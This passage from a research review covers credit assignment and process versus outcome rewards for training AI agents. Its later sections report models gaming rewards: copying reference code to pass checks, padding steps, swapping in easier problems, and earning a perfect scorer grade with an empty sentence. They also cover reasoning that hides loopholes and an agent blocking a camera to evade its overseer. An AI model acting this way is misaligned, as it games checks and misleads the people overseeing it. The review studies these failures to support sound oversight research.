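Suppose the predicted chance of success was 0.5 when the agent chose "clean the cup" and 0.7 when it next chose a subgoal. The first choice gets a credit of 0.2. At that next choice the cup is clean, and the chance of success is 0.7 if the agent switches subgoals but 0.4 if it keeps cleaning. If the agent switches 60% of the time in this situation, switching gets a credit of $0.4\times0.3=0.12$ and keeping the old subgoal gets $-0.6\times0.3=-0.18$. Each action within a stretch receives the change in $V^{\text{keep}}$ as its credit, except the last, for which the change is measured to $V^{\text{new}}$ at the next switch. Different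 parts of a message can therefore receive different credit, which partly addresses the second level of the problem.

Peng and colleagues prove that the resulting update is correct on average if the critic is perfect and $\lambda=1$. Their 7-billion-parameter model took about 50 updates to pass 80% success on ALFWorld, while PPO and GRPO took about 140. The benefit was large on tasks with several dependent parts. When the agent had to find two objects and put both away, it succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GiGPO.

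### Rewards that follow dependencies

Neither GiGPO's scores nor a single final reward can show that a failed attempt made progress before it went wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, published in October, list the conditions for completing a task and which of them depend on others. A language model reads each finished attempt and marks the turns in which the agent met, broke or repaired a condition. A fixed formula then calculates progress after turn $t$:

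$$\Phi(t)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}S_i(t)\,e^{-\lambda d_i(t)} .$$

Here $M$ is the number of conditions, and $S_i$ is 1 if the agent has met condition $i$ and 0 otherwise. The distance $d_i$ is the number of links from condition $i$ back to the nearest broken condition it depends on. A condition that depends on no broken condition keeps its full weight. The reward for a turn is the change in $\Phi$, which most of the experiments limit to 0.3 in either direction.

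Suppose a shopping task requires the right type of product, size, scent and price. Size and scent depend on the type, but price does not. If the agent has met all four conditions and then swaps the lotion for body wash, the type is wrong, and with $\lambda=1$ the size and scent count for only 0.37 each. Progress falls from 1 to 0.43, so the swap earns −0.57 before any limit is applied. Putting the lotion back earns +0.57. If the conditions were treated as a chain from type to size to scent to price, the swap would wrongly reduce the credit for price as well, and progress would fall to 0.14. In an experiment on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, replacing the true dependencies with a chain lowered success from 63.2% to 49.0%.

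The rule is flawed because a second error can raise a condition's weight by bringing the nearest broken condition closer to it. Suppose B depends on A, and both C and D depend on B. Breaking A lowers progress from 1 to 0.16, but then breaking B raises it to 0.18, so the second error earns a small reward.

Dependency rewards can also encourage progress that never leads to a result. On questions that required searching, they eventually made the agent search repeatedly without answering. The agent did better than GiGPO (41.6% to 39.5%) only when Chen, Zhang and colleagues also rewarded it for committing to an answer.

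These are success rates on ALFWorld for the three methods and GRPO, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Updates | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 150 | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| GiGPO | 150 | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| HiPER | 150 | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| GiGPO, trained for longer | 500 | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| GiGPO with dependency rewards | 500 | 96.9% | 98.6% |

For the larger model, GiGPO eventually does about as well as the others, so better credit assignment mostly shortens training. For the smaller model, longer training did not close the gap, although the 500-update results come from single training runs. Results for the same method also vary between research groups. Peng and colleagues measured 85.4% for GRPO with the larger model, compared with 77.6% in the original GiGPO experiments.

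The dependency rewards use a language model's judgment of every turn in addition to the final result. The model reads each attempt once, and one with 8 billion parameters judged turns about as well as the larger model used to train it. The method also needs a task with clear prerequisites, such as working through a shopping list. The right way to repair an unfamiliar program, however, may become clear only during the work.

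### When a record cannot show whether a step helped

GiGPO groups turns by what the agent observes (*TAPO*, 2026), so it treats attempts as being in the same situation when the environment looks the same. In the software repair, the agent could see "all 212 tests pass" both in an attempt that subtracts dates and in one that rounds up. If it then submits immediately in the first attempt but rereads the code before submitting in the second, the comparison favours submitting immediately, even though the earlier edit decided the result.

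Zhang proves that this kind of problem can be impossible to solve from a record of text, actions and outcomes. Suppose a website has two layouts, each appearing half the time. The agent can see the layout, but the text record leaves it out. The agent always clicks button 1 in layout 1 and button 0 in layout 0, and always succeeds. Two different worlds fit this record:

| Layout | Button clicked | Reward | Reward for the other button, world A | Reward for the other button, world B |
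|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, button 1 would always work and button 0 would work half the time, so the credit for clicking button 1 instead of button 0 is +1/2. In world B the buttons are reversed and the credit is −1/2. Both worlds produce the same record, so no method that uses only the record can determine even the sign of the credit, however many attempts the record contains.

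The trainer can make the missing comparison by restoring a saved state. It returns the environment to layout 1 and clicks button 0, which fails in world A and succeeds in world B. More generally, Zhang shows that the average difference between the two branches is an unbiased estimate of a step's credit, as long as both start from the same full state and follow the same rules for finishing and scoring the attempt. The trainer can restore the files in a software repair from a saved container, but it can't restore a live website or a customer's mood.

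The problem in this example arises because the action depends on something missing from the record. An ordinary policy gradient usually avoids this problem, because the trainer has all the text the model read, and the model's choice is random given that text. The risk is greater when a trainer learns from old logs, groups attempts by a partial view of their state, or uses another model to estimate what would have happened.

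### Scoring attempts that use tools

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether step labels help a scorer judge attempts that use tools. Its benchmark has 485 questions that require a model to combine tools such as a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter. For example, to work out how many two-inch boxes would fit in the largest U-Haul truck, the model has to look up the truck's dimensions before it can calculate.

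Nath and colleagues compared a process reward model, trained on up to 14,932 pairs of faulty and corrected steps, with an outcome reward model, trained on up to 11,654 pairs of original and corrected attempts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the original attempts, and GPT-4o corrected their faulty steps. The researchers trained both reward models on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, then had each choose the best of 30 attempts at every question. The process model did better at all four sizes and gained more from additional data. With all the data, it chose a correct attempt 42.65% of the time when the original Llama model wrote the attempts, compared with 23.89% for the outcome model. When a version of Llama trained on the corrected attempts wrote them, the process model chose correctly 60.25% of the time, about 11 points more than the outcome model.

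This is weaker evidence for step labels than it looks. The outcome model learned to prefer attempts that GPT-4o had corrected, even if the original also reached the right answer, so it did not learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. Nath and colleagues also tried four kinds of step label and four ways of combining step scores, and reported the best result. Using the highest step score gave the 60.25%, while the average, the minimum and the product all gave less than 26%. The highest score usually belonged to a late step, where the model may already have had most of the answer, so the process model was partly scoring outcomes too. The researchers did not use either scorer to train an agent by reinforcement learning.

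### How many tasks and attempts agents need

Recent training runs for software agents use far fewer attempts than R1-Zero's 5.3 million. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained for 80 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. That is 10,240 attempts, about 1/500 of R1-Zero's total. But each attempt could include up to 80 tool calls, and each run took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours, or one to two and a half GPU-minutes per attempt.

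The number of distinct tasks varies widely. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* makes repeated passes over 767 software tasks. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains on 4,518 tasks from only ten code repositories. Tasks from the same repository share much of their code and many conventions, so this set may be less varied than its size suggests.

Each task also needs a working environment with the right version of the program, its dependencies, and tests that distinguish good repairs from bad ones. *SETA* (2026) argues that human-made tasks are too scarce for reinforcement learning at scale, so its environments are synthetic. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), one existing method plants bugs automatically in real programs and has produced tens of thousands of tasks.

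Tasks produced automatically still need a lot of checking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that turn past changes to real programs into training tasks. The developers combined these with tasks from vendors and public collections, then ran tasks through the same submission and grading process as in training. They rewrote unclear descriptions where they could and excluded tasks with defects they could not fix. Training on outcomes saves developers from labelling every turn, but they must still check that each task can be solved and that its tests are sound.

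## How step scores and final rewards are gamed, and what this means for oversight

When tests are incomplete, as they would have been for the hotel's booking program without the October test, a model can learn over thousands of attempts to rely on whatever they miss. This is *reward gaming*, which most papers call "reward hacking". *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines it as earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

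Both final rewards and step scores can be gamed. A final reward comes from a checker, such as an answer key or a set of tests, and a model can pass the check without doing the task. A learned step scorer gives high scores to steps that resemble the good ones in its training data, so a model can score well with steps that only look right.

### Gaming the final check

*Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task comes with a working version that uses PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model has to write its own replacement. In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch version or wrapped it in error-handling code, and it earned a reward because the result was correct.

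The model was too weak for the task, which made the problem worse. It rarely wrote a working kernel, so the copies were probably the only attempts that received any reward. GRPO gives such rare successes extra weight, whether or not they are genuine.

Starting from a stronger model with 32 billion parameters helped, but did not end the gaming. Some tasks required the model to combine several operations into one kernel. It combined the simple ones and left the computationally demanding one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. Rules like this work well, but only against tricks that someone has already noticed.

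Some evidence suggests that training on outcomes makes models more likely to look for such tricks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero on tasks with tools. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that V3 exploited flaws in the evaluation 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and calls the comparison suggestive. The two share a base model, but V3 also learned from written examples and R1-Zero did not, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain the difference.

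The shortcuts in science questions described earlier may have a similar cause. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* conjectures that rewarding final answers makes guessing and checking a better policy than giving up, and gives a guessed answer the same reward as a derived one. No controlled training experiment has tested this yet.

### Gaming the step scores

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a scorer that comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One version of the reward was

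$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are marked correct and $y$ is 1 if the scorer accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the scorer rejects a ten-step solution because of one wrong step. The reward is 0.4 times the fraction of correct steps, or $0.4\times0.9=0.36$. If the model splits each of the nine correct steps in two, 18 of 19 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.38, although the solution is no better. The model learned to split steps in this way. After 80 updates it solved one problem in 19 steps, but after 270 updates it took 39 steps on the same problem, spreading simple additions over several steps.

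The model also exploited other versions of the reward. When one version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step. Without format rules, the model attempted the problem and then added a different one that it could solve. The scorer judged the solution to the second problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the actual tests fell almost to zero.

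Rahman and colleagues fixed the last problem by giving zero reward unless a solution contained exactly one answer with nothing after it. They avoided the other two by rewarding only the scorer's final verdict, though the scorer still went through the steps to reach it. With these changes, the model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained with the answer key. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, but the gap was about the same when the models made 16 attempts at every problem (45.2% compared with 41.4%).

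This is a good result for a scorer that learned without an answer key. However, the reward that worked was a single number for the whole attempt, so it did not identify which steps deserved credit. Another version used the step marks to reinforce only the correct steps of accepted solutions and discourage only the wrong steps of rejected ones. It scored 44.0% on three of the tests, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But without a penalty for extra steps, it produced even more padding, because the scorer missed most of the errors in long solutions.

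### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- it is hard to define a step in general reasoning;
- it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale;
- a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes resources and complicates the whole process.

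The developers found such scorers useful for choosing among finished solutions, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They also say their own failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

DeepSeek had the same concern about reward models that score whole answers. The last stage of R1's training used one for general requests such as writing, where no program can check the result. The developers used it only in the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because training with it for longer could lead R1 to game it.

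Research since then has only partly answered the three objections. Rahman and colleagues dealt with the first by training their model on 113,000 solutions with marked steps before reinforcement learning began. This is practical in mathematics, but a format for marking steps doesn't define what counts as a step in a legal argument or a software repair.

There has been more progress on judging steps. Rahman and colleagues had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A scorer trained on these votes reached 67.5% on ProcessBench, slightly better than one trained on checks made with the answer key (66.4%). Rahman and colleagues think the key biased the checker, which accepted bad steps when the final answer was right and rejected good ones when it was wrong.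 Human readers also tend to accept bad steps when the final answer is right.

The third objection still stands. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems using only scores from publicly available process reward models. With one Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

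To find out what the scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing their mathematics:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest remained after rewording, but it can't have come mainly from better mathematics, because accuracy stayed near zero.

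The other scorer, from the Qwen family, looks for the first wrong step, and a solution gets the score of its worst step. The model soon learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no errors, so it earned a perfect score, while accuracy fell to zero. The same scorer had resisted an earlier attack in which the researchers searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores it gave. Resisting one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe to train on.

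These tests were severe because the model was too small to solve many AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning a high score properly, and the reward never checked the final answer. Any such check would have given the empty solution no reward, and some methods add one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method for writing code in which the reward for reasoning depends on whether the program runs successfully. However, failed attempts then earn nothing for their good steps, although step scores would add the most information in those attempts.

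Similar gaming occurs when the training task is to write criticism. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned a process reward when its criticisms matched those written by people. At first the reward measured how many of the human criticisms the model covered, so the model wrote far too many. A stricter measure worked for a while, but after longer training the model began repeating identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the comparison program check for repetition first.

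Current methods can therefore keep gaming under control for a while, at least in mathematics, if developers watch for new tricks, but they have not removed the problem. The models trained by Rahman's and Tiwari's groups were also at most about a hundredth the size of R1-Zero, so these experiments don't show whether step scorers would now be worth using at DeepSeek's scale.

### The safety case for supervising steps

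Some researchers favour process supervision even if it does not improve results. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argue for it in a 2022 essay, "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". They describe a spectrum from systems that people judge only by results to systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly.

Some tasks have outcomes that arrive too late to train on, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years. People already trust some work of this kind because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

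But steps that people approve of are not always correct. Recchia and colleagues describe this danger in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A system may recognise the best answer from many small patterns that it can't put into words. If another answer is easier to defend, training can reward the system for choosing that one. The same could happen when people approve individual steps. Engineers could test many of the telescope's parts, so they did not have to rely on approval alone.

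Stuhlmüller and Byun's next premise is that people can divide long tasks into short ones that make sense separately. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that are unreliable or about different people, and summarise the rest. A person could demonstrate or check each step.

However, people often miss errors in such work. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers of summaries found about 50% more flaws when they could also read criticisms written by a model, so without help they had found at most about two-thirds of the flaws that people could find. Those texts were fairly simple, and the clinicians who reviewed medical explanations often disagreed about which sentences were wrong. Better tools for reviewers would weaken this objection, though the tools can make mistakes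 too. In a reply to Ought's essay, one reader suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome more carefully.

A measure of outcomes usually can't distinguish what is good from what only seems good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that sufficiently capable systems will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work, with possibly catastrophic results. If nobody trains the system on outcomes, there is no outcome measure to corrupt, which they call "safety by construction".

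This removes one target for gaming, but a model can still game the approval of each step. The padded solutions and the empty opening sentence are small examples. The argument is much weaker when the step labels come from outcomes, as Math-Shepherd's do, because training on them is still indirectly training on outcomes.

Stuhlmüller and Byun accept that process-based systems may perform worse. They write that, on any one measure, developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", and note that it replaced more structured systems in vision and language. Developers will therefore be under pressure to switch to it. Stuhlmüller and Byun conclude that people should develop process-based systems now, before outcome-based ones become too established to replace.

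OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) announced the findings of Lightman and colleagues and described them as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also gave better results. But those findings concerned choosing among finished solutions, not training a model to solve problems, and OpenAI said it did not know whether the benefit would extend beyond mathematics. Evidence from training is mixed. Training with Rahman and colleagues' scorer worked better than training with the answer key, but in an experiment cited by Recchia and colleagues, training a model to write solutions that are easier to check modestly reduced its accuracy on school mathematics.

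OpenAI also claimed that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The reward does apply to the reasoning, and Uesato and colleagues found fewer wrong steps after training on worked traces. But the claim matters for safety only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) considers models that find a loophole, such as an answer leaked in the prompt, and then write a plausible solution that never mentions it. A reviewer could approve every line and still not know where the answer came from. Rewarding written reasoning for its appearance can also make it a less reliable record of what the model did.

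### Approving one step at a time

Steps that each look acceptable can also do harm together, which Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*. They argue that ordinary step rewards don't prevent it, because reinforcement learning still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The model learns a process that looks good and leads to a high final reward, even if it gets there in a way nobody wanted.

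In one of their experiments, a model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. An overseer, here another language model, scores the tests for whether they are valid and correct, but not for how much of the task they cover. The test score has one-tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose the model can write either thorough tests, of which its code would pass 40%, or easy ones, which its code would always pass. If both sets are correct, the total rewards are

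$$\text{thorough: } 0.1+0.4=0.5,\qquad \text{easy: } 0.1+1=1.1 .$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours easy tests, although no single step breaks a rule.

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. These are the quantities that each method tries to maximise when choosing step $a$ in situation $s$:

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad \text{MONA: } r(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a).$$

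Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $V$ is the reward the model can expect from there on. MONA replaces this last term with $r^A$, the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. In the programming example, both sets of tests earn 0.1 at the first step, so the model has no incentive to write easy ones. An overseer who also looked at coverage would prefer the thorough tests.

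In the real experiment, the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward than the ordinarily trained model, but its code did better on high-quality tests that neither model had trained on.

Another experiment, about loan applications, shows more clearly what kind of performance MONA gives up. The model summarised each application and then made a decision, and it was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality, but matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than is possible without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as high as is possible without it, and changing only the nationality in an application did not affect its performance. MONA gave up as much as 30 percentage points of performance,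 but that performance was undesirable because it came from using nationality.

In MONA, the approval has to be a prediction of how an action will turn out, made without running the task to its end. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of a model finish the loan task and used the result as approval, the loan decisions again depended on nationality. Continuation labels like Math-Shepherd's also come from letting a model finish the task, so they are unsuitable for MONA, however accurate they are.

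MONA can also give up performance that people do want. In the earlier example of methods B and C, using B carefully was best and earned 1. Suppose the overseer expects careless work after either method. B then looks worthless and C looks worth 1/2, so the model chooses C. At the second step the model works carefully because that earns more immediately, and it gets 2/3. This is more than the overseer would have earned by working carelessly, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained with MONA never does worse than an expert whose expected results supply the approval. But the model misses the best choice because the overseer did not foresee it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and that a model trained with MONA would probably never have learned.

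MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A model can also learn to make a step sound more useful than it is. The experiments with language models had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They do not recommend it for current systems, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct gaming in those.

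Agents can also be trained to look a few steps ahead instead of one, with the overseer's approval covering everything after that. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with two boxes, where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn slightly less than 1. But the agent can push in both boxes and earn nearly 2 if it first blocks the camera with one of them. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this. When the overseer's approval was inaccurate, agents that looked only one move ahead often failed to push in any box, but agents that looked some intermediate distance ahead still behaved as intended.
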